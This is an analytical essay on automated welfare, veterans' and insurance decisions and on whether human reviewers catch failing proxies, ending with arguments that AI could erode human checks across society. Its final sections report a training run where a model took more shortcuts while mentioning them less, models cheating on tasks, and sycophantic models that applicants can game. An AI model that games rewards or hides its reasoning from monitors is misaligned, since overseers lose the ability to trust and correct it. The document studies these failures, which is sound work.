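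The Ombudsman's second report also shows what staff learned by talking to people. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone, and it rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. Often the person had been ill, or had confused one requirement with another and turned up at the wrong time or place. In a separate set of 3,820 assessments in 2024, officers found that 51% of people were not capable of meeting the requirements their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before.

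This is good evidence that an officer can uncover soft information that a count of demerits leaves out. But the decisions the officers overturned were also human decisions, made by providers who were supposed to know the person better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed that the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves to a stranger. It also recommended that the department tell providers when officers overturned their decisions, so that the providers could learn from the reversals.

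Cancellations were still on hold in December 2025. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million to repair the system, largely to pay for human decision-makers.

### When silence counts as an answer

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Child Benefit scheme all treated a missing reply as confirmation of what had been inferred from the number. An officer who doubted a mismatch used to telephone the recipient or ask an employer for pay records. The new schemes sent a letter or online request and waited for a deadline. People may miss the deadline because they are guilty, but also because they have moved, are ill or cannot face a form with 70 questions.

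Counting people who do not reply as ineligible can also make a scheme look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency suspends payments to 100 people, of whom 50 are ineligible and do not reply. Of the 50 eligible people, 40 prove their case and ten never reply. If the agency ends payments to everyone who has not replied, it will record 60 ineligible claimants instead of 50. The suspensions will appear to be right 60% of the time instead of 50%, and the ten errors will help to justify the next round. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so its figures for ineligible claimants in both the pilot and the rollout may include some eligible people.

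### Bad from the start, or drift?

These schemes caused a great deal of harm, but very little of it came from proxy drift. Averaged pay was always a bad guide to what somebody with irregular work had earned in a particular fortnight, and its accuracy did not decline between 2015 and 2019. Michigan's mismatches never measured intent either. In both places, the agency took a number that was useful for choosing which files to examine and used it to decide the outcome. The count of missed requirements in the Penalty Zone meant the same in 2023 as in 2021, but the law had changed.

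Only the Child Benefit scheme clearly involved drift. Once the travel data covered five years instead of one, a match became a weaker sign that the claimant currently lived abroad. But this happened alongside the other changes, and nobody has separated its effect from theirs.

The four cases therefore support a narrower claim than the one about drift. Where an agency relies on a weak proxy, a person who looks for other evidence can prevent harm to people who have done nothing wrong. The Royal Commission, in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm that Robodebt did. But the pressure that finally led agencies to correct their rules came mostly from outside the office that applied them, including from lawyers, courts, journalists and the people affected. Front-line staff in Australia had also seen the problem, but their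 managers did not want to hear about it.

### Inquiries examine failures

Governments appoint inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries don't show how often automatic rules fail. A rule that works for ten years, or makes only a few small mistakes, gets no Royal Commission. A collection of scandals would also leave out the Dutch tax returns that computers decided correctly. If governments ran 1,000 automatic rules and four failed disastrously, a reader who knew only the inquiries would see just the four that failed.

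Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who know how a scheme ended can search its emails for people who predicted the outcome, and they will often find some. Officials may have sent similar warnings about schemes that turned out well, but nobody has gone back to collect them. This matters less for Robodebt, where the advice identified the exact legal flaw, than for cases where staff only vaguely sensed that something was wrong.

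Schemes run by people also fail, as US bank supervision did in the 1980s. Researchers could test whether removing human interpretation makes failure more likely, but they would need to choose automatic and human-run schemes before knowing their outcomes, then measure the errors in each. The Royal Commission proposed a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. If that body chose some of its audits at random, it could supply the data on automatic schemes for this comparison.

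## Human reviewers and the law that requires them

Many governments have tried to prevent failures like these by passing laws that require a person to approve each decision. But staff in Michigan took part in thousands of fraud findings that later reviews overturned. Whether a reviewer protects anyone depends on whether their employer lets them overrule the algorithm, and on how well people correct its errors when they are allowed to.

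### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed kinds of risk score. Green uses "oversight" to mean what a person does when the algorithm produces a result in a particular case, which is close to the interpretive step. For example, a judge might decide whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

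Green objects that, according to most of the research, people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can, and the documents that do discuss such research mostly warn that people trust algorithms too much. Green also thinks that the promise of a reviewer itself does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and gives the agency a junior employee to blame when the algorithm fails.

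Human reviewers can fail by trusting an algorithm too much, but they can also use their discretion in ways that make outcomes less equal. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes studies of US judges who could see a risk score and were free to ignore it. In Kentucky, which had introduced its score partly to reform bail, judges disregarded recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew as a result, and the total number of releases did not rise. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score.

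Reviewers may also ignore a tool's output. In 2020 Pennsylvania courts began scoring defendants from 0 to 18 on their risk of being convicted again within three years of leaving prison. If the score is low or high, the judge sees a box with the words "Additional Information", which suggests ordering a background report before sentencing. Pruss interviewed 23 officials, 15 of them judges, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the box. The state sentencing commission's first analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

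Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts and the commission operated. Counties already had their own habits about ordering background reports, and information about the tool did not reach judges properly. The commission had also removed the most controversial parts of the tool after public criticism. The final version hid the score and how it compared with other people's, both of which an earlier version had shown, so judges had very little to interpret.

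The sample is small, since only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, and judges have more independence than most officials who work with scores. But the result counts against an assumption Pruss finds in many studies, that officials will follow whatever a computer recommends.

Green does not want to remove reviewers and let algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency. But both steps happen before the algorithm is in use, so they could not catch a score that was accurate when approved and became less accurate later.

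### Where reviewers improved the result

People sometimes correct algorithms successfully. Pruss cites a study of a Pennsylvania program that helps call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The screeners produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the program alone would have, by considering each family's situation as a whole and allowing for what the program could not take into account. Virginia's judges did something similar for young defendants, whose sentences would have become longer if the judges had followed the score. However, both results concern fairness between groups, and a smaller gap does not prove that more individual decisions were right.

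A more direct test is to check each override against the evidence in the file. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation to almost six million people, and its staff use software that calculates ratings and warns of possible mistakes. Staff can override the software if they give a reason. For *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026), the department's inspector general drew a sample of overrides from April to September 2024 and estimated the totals:

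| Type of override | Estimated number | Unwarranted | Warranted, but with a poor reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a calculated rating or start date, or passing a warning about housebound benefits | 24,100 | None found | None found |
| Passing a warning about repeat medical examinations or about rating the same symptoms twice | 26,600 | 5,200 | 4,700 |

About 90% of staff overrides were therefore correct. The sample for the first row contained only 46 overrides, so it could have missed a few bad ones. The review also looked only at overrides, so it does not show how often staff accepted a wrong result, the failure that most concerns Green.

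The system was designed so that these overrides could help the department improve its software. In January 2018 the department required its local quality teams to review overrides. It withdrew the procedures for these reviews a year later and dropped the requirement in July 2020. Staff went on overriding the software tens of thousands of times a year, but nobody regularly studied the overrides. The comments on faulty hospital alerts in Boston had also gone unread.

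The evidence from college advising concerns what advisers know about students that isn't in any file. A randomised trial at Georgia State University assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers, who used software that flagged students at risk, and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years the first group had slightly better grades and about six more course credits on average, and after six years its graduation rate was 7% higher. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) uses the advisers' records to study whether their judgment contributed to these results.

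Two students have the same grades, test scores and family finances, and an adviser tells one of them to see a careers counsellor. If advisers chose between such students at random, and the advice made no difference, the students who received it would later do about as well as the others. The researchers found that the two groups' results differed for five kinds of advice. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly aimed at particular students using knowledge that an algorithm would not have had. This fits the advisers' notes, in which they wrote about students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

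The test can rule out expertise but cannot prove it. The two groups would also differ if the advice had worked equally well for anyone who received it, even if the adviser had picked names at random. About one test in 20 will also pass by chance at the threshold the researchers used. The researchers also lacked details of the risk model the advisers had seen, so they could only compare the advisers' choices with the data an algorithm might have used.

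Schechtman and colleagues note that Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial with clear benefits. Software and a written procedure were evidently not enough elsewhere, though the trial cannot show that better advisers made the difference. Working conditions at Georgia State were favourable. Three advisers at a time shared the 520 students, and they held about ten meetings per student over four years. An alert there led to a conversation, so a wrong alert took up only half an hour of the student's time.

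### Volume and production targets

Other reviewers have minutes to decide. Schechtman and colleagues summarise research that found people rely more on an algorithm when they have to decide quickly.

One senior employee at VA's Philadelphia office gave final approval to about 85,300 disability decisions between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years, an extreme case of hurried approval that did not involve an algorithm. The employee was supposed to check that the award and the letter were accurate, which usually meant opening several documents. The VA Office of Inspector General calculated in *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) that each approval took an average of 4.7 minutes, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same job. At their pace, the work would have needed nearly five full-time people.

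The inspectors sampled 32 approvals from the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27 of them. Some errors were procedural and did not affect anyone's payment. The inspectors thought that some had probably occurred because the employee had not opened the necessary documents, but they did not sample the work of slower colleagues, so the share of errors due to haste is unknown.

Managers knew about the pace. In October 2023 one regional director wrote to others that 25 approvals an hour was unrealistic unless the employee approved everything. But this employee's approvals made up more than 35% of the Philadelphia office's yearly target for completed claims, and the target counted towards the office director's performance rating. The office's leaders defended the arrangement. They later set a limit of eight to ten approvals an hour, which still allowed only six to eight minutes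 for each. The employee sometimes exceeded the limit.

The department's quality checks found nothing wrong, and the employee met the quality standard every year. Checkers normally reviewed three of a senior employee's cases each month, whether that person had completed 100 or 2,000. Over three years this comes to 108 cases, or about one in 800 of the Philadelphia approvals.

VA has since put its whole staff under more pressure to work quickly. According to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026), employees must spend 80% of their hours working on cases, and time lost to computer failures or training counts against them. Those who miss their targets can lose their jobs. The department has also raised quotas for lawyers at its appeals board. In a survey commissioned by their union, 93% of the lawyers said they no longer had time for a completely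 fresh review of each appeal. Some now send a case back as soon as they find one error, without looking for others.

The main target, the claims backlog, is itself a proxy. It counts claims that have waited at least 125 days, and it fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to about 70,000 in the summer of 2026. A wrong denial reduces it as much as a correct award does. Employees told NOTUS that the clock restarts when a veteran appeals, so the same dispute can continue without appearing in the backlog.

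VA replies that, by its own figures, about 83% of claims are free of errors, up from a low of about 79% in 2024. An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that its auditors find more errors than the department does, because the department's checkers use a limited checklist. The share of claims that VA denies rose from 35% to 39% in just over a year, but a change in the kinds of claims it receives could also explain that. So there is good evidence that reviewers have less time, but the evidence that they make more mistakes as a result is disputed.

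### When a summary stands in for the file

Automation can also change what a reviewer looks at. VA's Automated Decision Support searches a veteran's records for evidence and prepares a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim. The War Horse reported in May 2026 that the department used it for more than 170 diagnostic codes. A former VA official told the outlet that gathering and making sense of evidence used to take about 86% of the time a claim was pending, so the tool could save a lot of time. But an employee searching the file might also have found something that nobody had thought to look for.

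In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) calls this kind of change a shift of control to whoever prepares the record. The official who signs keeps the formal power to decide, but approving a polished draft takes far less effort than going back to the documents. An employee who reads only the summary sheet cannot notice what the software left out.

Early results at VA support this. Fox News reported that more than a quarter of 60 blood-pressure claims in the inspector general's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) ended in wrong decisions. The War Horse reported that the software missed relevant information, failed to recognise duplicates and identified false evidence. An employee with access to the full file made the final decision in such claims.

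VA says it has since improved the software, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025, but complaints have continued. A former employee told The War Horse that the tool was "hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had overlooked. In November 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that, according to VA employees, an automated tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. These accounts explain how errors happen, but employees who notice an error cannot tell how common it is across the country.

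The department had also planned software that would propose a rating for an employee to approve. It told The War Horse that it has paused the plan indefinitely. Approving the proposed rating would have been the quickest way for an employee with a quota to finish a claim.

### An allowance of days at NaviHealth

NaviHealth's targets for nursing-home stays restricted reviewers in a different way. Its case managers had plenty of information, since they spoke to patients, gathered the medical records and ran the nH Predict program. They then recommended either more care or an end to payment, and a company doctor made the final decision. But Ross and Herman (2023), the STAT reporters who obtained the company's documents, found that the 2023 target allowed the combined stays of a case manager's patients to exceed the program's prediction by no more than 1%. If the program predicted a total of 100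 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101.

Suppose the program predicts ten days for each of the ten patients, and one catches pneumonia and needs 20. The total is now 110 days, and the case manager can meet the target only if each of the other nine leaves a day early. Giving one patient an extra day therefore takes a day from another, much as in the model of a caseworker with a limited number of overrides. The difference is that the other patients here may lose days that the program had predicted they would need.

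The company told the reporters that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It said supervisors would look into the reasons when somebody missed the target, and that the target did not apply to the care of any individual patient. Former case managers gave a different account. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had dismissed her for missing performance goals that included length of stay, though it had also cited late paperwork.

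A target like this also makes drift hard to detect. If patients began arriving sicker than before and the program predicted stays that were too short, the first sign would normally be that patients stayed longer than predicted. Case managers who have to keep stays within 1% of the prediction remove that sign. If the company then adds those shortened stays to the records the program uses to make predictions, the new data will seem to confirm that short stays are normal.

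Appeals could still reveal the problem, but slowly. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was predicted to need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year passed before a judge found the insurer's reasoning speculative at best and ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of care. Ross and Herman report that when a patient appealed, managers asked case managers what had gone wrong, meaning how the patient could have left on time rather than whether the prediction had been right.

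### What counts as a human decision

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which owns NaviHealth, depends on who made these decisions. Federal law overrode several of the patients' claims. The remaining claims are based on the insurer's own policy documents, in which it said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The patients allege that the company used the program instead, and the judge has to consider whether doing so would have broken that promise. A patient whose insurer had made no such promise could not bring this claim.

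The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the performance reviews, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care, going back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed the program to replace doctors' judgment, but not the program's code, data or rules. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and the program in 2019. The order leaves open whether the program decides coverage, but by requiring documents on pay and discipline, the court recognised that a doctor's signature does not settle that question.

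The court does not expect the case to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August 2026, the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

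Governments have tried to define human involvement in advance. Three of the policies in Green's survey use quite different tests:

- Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".
- Canada requires federal agencies with high-risk AI systems to ensure that people intervene during the process and make the final decision.
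- Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances, but only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

Whether NaviHealth's process would meet a legal requirement for human review depends on the requirement's wording. It would seem to pass a test like Canada's, because a doctor made the final decision. Under a law about "solely" automated decisions, a court would have to decide whether that word covers a decision that a person signs after relying heavily on a computer's output. A requirement for "meaningful" review would be the hardest to meet, because staff can hardly review a prediction meaningfully if they risk their jobs by disagreeing with it.

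A clearer rule may still have little force. The PACT Act, a 2022 US law that extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, includes the principle that automation of claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to make the decisions to grant benefits. But this was one of several principles that the department had to address in a modernisation plan for Congress.

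The department was already automating one kind of claim from start to finish. If a veteran dies of a condition caused by military service, the surviving family can receive a monthly payment. Since 2020, VA's software has been able to read the death certificate and application, grant the payment and write the letter without a human. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that the plan sent to Congress did not fully explain this. FedScoop reported that an official told a congressional hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That may have been correct, because the automated claims are survivors' claims, not disability claims.

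The software can grant claims but cannot deny them, so an employee considers every claim before it is denied. The inspectors estimated that the software made about 8,100 decisions in the year to August 2024 and that the evidence supported most of them. At least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. In some cases the software had not verified that the claimant was eligible, and in others there was no medical evidence linking the death to military service.

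The inspectors did not measure how often employees make the same mistakes, so their review cannot show that a human decision would have been better. The department could not have made a fair comparison either, because its quality checklist for automated claims was less demanding. It mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its rules, and it left out whether those rules produced a proper decision under the law.

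Nearly all of the 8,100 cases also failed to meet legal or procedural requirements, mostly in how the decision or letter explained the outcome. US law requires VA to summarise the evidence it considered and list any findings in the claimant's favour, whether a person or a program made the decision. Unlike a rule about reviewers, this gives claimants something they can check for themselves. When the inspectors shared their early results in March 2025, the department removed one of the requirements, a detailed written explanation, from its manual for both automated and human decisions. A sample from autumn 2025 contained similar errors.

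### What a reviewer needs

For the interpretive step to be real, a reviewer needs enough time to consider the case, information that does not come from the algorithm, and authority to disagree without being punished for it. To restrain drift as well as correct individual errors, the reviewer also needs a way to get the rule changed. Few of the reviewers in these studies clearly had all four:

| Reviewers | Time | Independent information | Authority | Route to change the rule |
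|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State advisers | About ten meetings per student | Conversations with students | Yes | Not studied |
| Pennsylvania judges | Not studied | The rest of the case | Yes | Objections changed the tool before its launch |
| VA claims staff | Short, because of quotas | The veteran's full file | Yes, if they give a reason | Reviews of overrides ended by 2020 |
| NaviHealth case managers | One had 27 patients at once | Patients and medical records | Little, according to former staff | None reported |

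The main problem was usually that employers made it hard for reviewers to use the information they had, either by allowing a few minutes for each case or by penalising people who departed from the prediction. VA's staff had the file, and NaviHealth's staff had met the patients.

The legal tests mostly concern authority. Canada's wording gives a person the final decision, and Washington's implies that the person must be able to use that authority. "Meaningful" might also be read to require independent information and adequate time, but none of the terms "meaningful", "solely" and "final" specifies how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour. A regulator could examine, as the Minnesota court did, what targets reviewers have and what happens to those who miss them. It could also ask for the average time per case, which was enough to raise suspicion in Philadelphia.

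None of the three tests requires an agency to collect its reviewers' objections and act on them, yet the claim that reviewers restrain drift depends on agencies doing so. Australia's jobseeker penalties point to another gap, because the law gave officers a new discretion but nobody changed the software to let them use it.

VA has agreed to its inspector general's recommendations on overrides and is testing a dashboard that should show managers which warnings and calculations staff override most often. It aims to finish the dashboard by 31 December 2026. Somebody with the authority to correct the software will then have to find out whether the staff or the software was wrong.

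## The argument that AI could remove this check across society

In most of these cases, one institution automated a decision while the institutions around it stayed much as they were. Fresno's council could overrule the city's water enforcement, and the Solicitor-General could advise the Australian government that parts of Robodebt were unlawful. Some researchers think that AI could displace people from so many institutions at once that this kind of rescue would stop working. Their argument has four premises:

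1. AI makes it cheap to measure people's circumstances and to act on the result, so more metrics will trigger action directly.
2. Institutions have roughly served people's interests partly because people carried out their decisions and could soften or refuse them.
3. Without those people, drift builds up and nobody sees it.
4. The institutions that would normally correct one another are automating too.

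The conclusion is that institutions could gradually stop serving people, who would by then have little power to change them.

The argument does not assume that AI has goals or a mind, so it is separate from the better-known fear that an AI system might deliberately seize power. All four premises would still make sense with "cheap software" in place of "AI". Robodebt averaged people's pay by simple division, and it still charged people money they did not owe. AI matters here because it can take over work that older software could not do, such as reading a letter or answering a telephone call.

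### Two accounts of what people contribute

An early version of this argument appears in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can test many messages and keep the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between what can be achieved on easily measured goals and on other goals, since it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. Police forces, for example, would reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, but eventually they would do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

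In this account, people contribute mainly by repairing the proxies, and for a while they can notice when a measure has gone wrong, improve it and restrict the worst abuses. As the systems become more complex, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning and have to be found by trial and error, which is again guided by something easy to measure. Christiano describes people who change rules, and does not claim that a clerk who handles individual cases keeps a measure accurate.

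An optimiser can be any process that repeats what scored well, including a company that runs more of its most successful advertisement, although some of the essay's language, such as "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", suggests purpose. The essay's second part makes a different argument, about AI systems that come to seek influence, but Christiano sees no clear boundary between the two kinds of failure.

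Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human participation keeps economies, cultures and states broadly producing what people want. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for instance, cannot ignore them completely. The paper uses governments that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when that dependence weakens, since they need their citizens' taxes less.

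Kulveit and colleagues also cite Lipsky's work on street-level bureaucrats to argue that human discretion filters the letter of the law, and they add that soldiers and police officers can question or refuse orders. They think these checks could disappear without any AI system scheming, because institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully follows the goals it was given for its own task.

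Bargaining power is separate from interpretation. A taxpayer has some bargaining power without interpreting anything, and a loan officer who interprets files may have very little. The evidence from hospitals, lending and welfare is only about interpretation, so the argument about taxes and labour could still be right even if front-line discretion turned out to restrain drift very little.

### How well the premises hold up

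There is good evidence that automatic action takes little human work. Robodebt's software let Australia pursue far more mismatches than its officers could have examined. Schneier on Security describes copyright enforcement as already almost fully automated. It reports that programs scan the internet and send hundreds of millions of notices a day, demanding that recipients remove particular material or prove that it is lawful.

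But institutions do not always automate what they could automate cheaply. Fresno went back to its inspectors, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs paused software that would have proposed disability ratings. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome such reluctance, because a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that does not. This argument is more convincing for a lender than for a city's water department, which has no competitors.

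The second premise is only partly right. Subprime lending is the best evidence for it, since credit scores became worse at predicting default as lenders stopped considering other information. But Boston's housing staff used their discretion to defeat racial integration. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies run by people have done terrible things, but argue that dependence on people still set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This limit is very loose, since a poverty score or a hospital alert could mislead its users for decades without bringing down a state.

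Niu offers indirect evidence that drift might build up unseen. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, higher state capacity and more digital administration were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of each country's AI sector. Niu suggests that efficient administrations absorb errors internally, before the public can see and contest them. But capable governments may simply make fewer errors, which would also lower the number of public incidents. Niu presents the comparison as a test of whether the idea is plausible, not as a measure of how safe the systems are.

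Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much control people had handed over to AI, but not whether the results had become worse. Measuring the results would be hard, because many of the societal systems involved have no outside standard for how well they serve people.

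The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence. Lawyers, courts, journalists and the people affected were mainly responsible for stopping Robodebt and Michigan's false fraud findings. Automating a benefits office leaves all of them in place. Society as a whole could lose its ability to correct such faults only if these groups weakened too.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think they might. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages. These people still have an income, but they rely on the government for it and have less influence over the government because it no longer depends on their taxes. On a smaller scale, if a tribunal reads appeals with the same language model the agency uses, it may overlook whatever the agency overlooked. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the case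 for them rests on incentives and analogies, because no society has yet automated to that extent.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and sometimes reverse it. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to walk through. Jedlička also suggests that expecting very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

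The scenarios include some resistance, but in them it fails. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies profiting from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Christiano expects some states to "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. These replies answer part of the objection, but they depend on the assumption that resistance puts those who resist at a serious disadvantage and usually comes too late. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and culture. Governments eventually regulated tobacco heavily, so the example also partly supports Jedlička.

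Judging by Fresno and Robodebt, resistance can succeed at very different speeds. Fresno's council gave way within a year, while Robodebt continued for nearly three years after heavy public criticism began. Neither the city nor the Australian government risked losing a market or a war by stopping. The prediction that resistance will fail is strongest for companies and armies, because they might face those risks.

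An older objection is that people soon learn where a new tool does not work, usually without doing much harm. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an online response to Christiano, gives the example of George Dantzig, a mathematician who invented an efficient method for solving a large class of planning problems and used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several attempts later he settled for a common-sense diet. But Dantzig read each menu before anybody cooked it, so his experience illustrates the interpretive step and is a poor guide to what would happen if a computer ordered the food without anyone checking the menu.

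Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He argued that if people had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harm such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. A gradual loss of control would therefore not last, because people would either reverse it or lose control almost completely. Christiano was less pessimistic than his essay might suggest, and wrote earlier in the 2019 exchange that in his median outcome people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

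Shulman's objection depends on AI being able to help detect when a measure has gone wrong. This is harder if the AI systems were themselves developed using a measure that nobody was monitoring.

### A penalty that reached the wrong target

AI companies use automatic triggers whenever they train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually nobody reads the attempt before the adjustment. The score is a proxy for good work, and a model can often raise it by a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault the test was meant to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears in that reasoning.

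Google discussed what can go wrong in October 2026 (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
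|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are reasonably reliable, for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 by the end, and the number taken silently rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

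Training penalized reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so such reasoning became less common, while the shortcuts themselves could still earn a high score. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The experiment was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

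The run is a clear case of drift under an automatic trigger, but it also shows how an institution can find drift without reading every case in advance. Google's researchers compared the first measure with a second one taken from the solutions. A chart of Colombia's poverty scores would have similarly exposed the false scores there.

A second measure is also needed to judge reported improvements. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is real progress if the testers looked at what the models did. If they had counted only what the models admitted, the measured rate of cheating could have fallen for the same reason as in Google's run.

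### Could AI do the interpreting?

Perhaps the best reply to the whole argument is that AI can both read cases and act on them. Institutions often stopped having people read files because there were too many. A language model could have run the early employment check that the UK's tax authority dropped because it lacked experienced staff.

A supervisor would need 1,000 hours to check the files of 12,000 call-centre agents, which would cost $30,000 at $30 an hour. If a model could read each file for ten cents, the same check would cost $1,200. AI might then restore interpretive slack in places where nobody has read the files for years.

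For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent did not, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, with little success. Their later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with judges on which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

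So the models were more faithful to the law, and anyone who has lost a case because the other side was more likeable would welcome that. But good use of slack sometimes means not applying a rule in full, as when Richard Kuh charged addicts with lesser crimes. An institution could tell a model to consider hardship, and the model might do so more evenly than a group of officials would. But whoever wrote the instruction would then decide how much leniency everybody got, much as the designers of the Dutch student grant system did.

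The experiments also supplied all the relevant facts on paper, but real files leave things out. Australian officers overturned many of the failures reported in the Penalty Zone after talking to the jobseekers. A model could also hold such conversations, at any hour and without a queue. Mock appeals cannot show whether people would tell a model as much as they tell an officer, so this would have to be tested in a benefits office.

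Consistency is a disadvantage when the reader is wrong. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 200 people for the same unusual reason, and 20 officers read ten files each. If half the officers recognise the reason, 100 people get the right result, and the disagreement between officers is a sign that something is wrong with the rule. Twenty copies of one model will probably treat all 200 people alike. That is better if the model recognises the reason, but if it doesn't, all 200 get the wrong result and there is no disagreement to investigate. Using models from several companies might help, though mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion in Lee's pricing experiments.

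People can also learn to game an AI reader. Niu cites research in which language models agreed with users' stated opinions even when they were wrong, and connects this to training that rewards answers human evaluators like. An applicant might exploit this by confidently stating the conclusion they want. A trick that fools a popular model would work at every institution that uses it, not just on one officer's cases. As in Frankel and Kartik's college example, the harm would depend on how much people differed in their ability to game the system. Someone with a paid adviser could gain an advantage over someone who simply described what had happened.

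Checking the model's written reasons might not reveal the problem. If an agency trained its AI reader with a penalty for mentioning a savings target, the reader could, as in Google's run, mention the target less often while being influenced by it just as much. It would be safer for people to decide a random sample of cases themselves, using information that did not come from the model. One per cent of 12,000 files is 120, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. This would not find rare errors, but it could reveal a widespread one if the reviewers had enough time and freedom to disagree.

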